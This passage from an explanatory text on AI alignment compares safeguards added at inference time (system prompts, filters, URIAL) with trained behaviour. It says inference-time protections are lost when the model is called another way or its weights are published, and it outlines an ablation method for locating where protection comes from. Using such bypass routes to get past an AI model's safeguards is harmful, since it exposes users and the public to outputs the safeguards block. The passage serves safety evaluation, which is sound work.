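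People without access to a model's weights can still use most inference-time methods. A hospital could add its own checks to a vendor's model, and a user could choose among responses with a personal reward model without affecting anyone else. Training a single model for all users tends to build in one compromise between their preferences.

Trained behaviour is more durable than behaviour added at inference time. A system prompt, filter or selection rule works only on requests that pass through it, so its protection is lost if another team calls the model by a different route or the vendor publishes the weights. A base model aligned with URIAL returns to continuing text when someone deletes the prompt. Trained behaviour stays with the model when it moves to a new product, although anyone who has the weights can weaken it with further training.

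Removable safeguards can also be useful. A vendor can give most customers a model behind a strict filter and give vetted security researchers the same model behind a looser one, without training two versions. The vendor then has to control who gets the looser filter, because the underlying model may be able to do everything the strict filter blocks.

To find the source of the protection, a developer can run the same harmful and harmless requests through the full system, then without the system prompt, then without the filter or selection step, and then through the bare model. Suppose the full system gives a harmful answer to 1% of the harmful requests and the bare model to 40%. The system may be safe enough to offer as a hosted service if the operator controls every route to the model, but the 1% figure would not show that the weights are safe to publish, because anyone who downloaded them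 could run the bare model.
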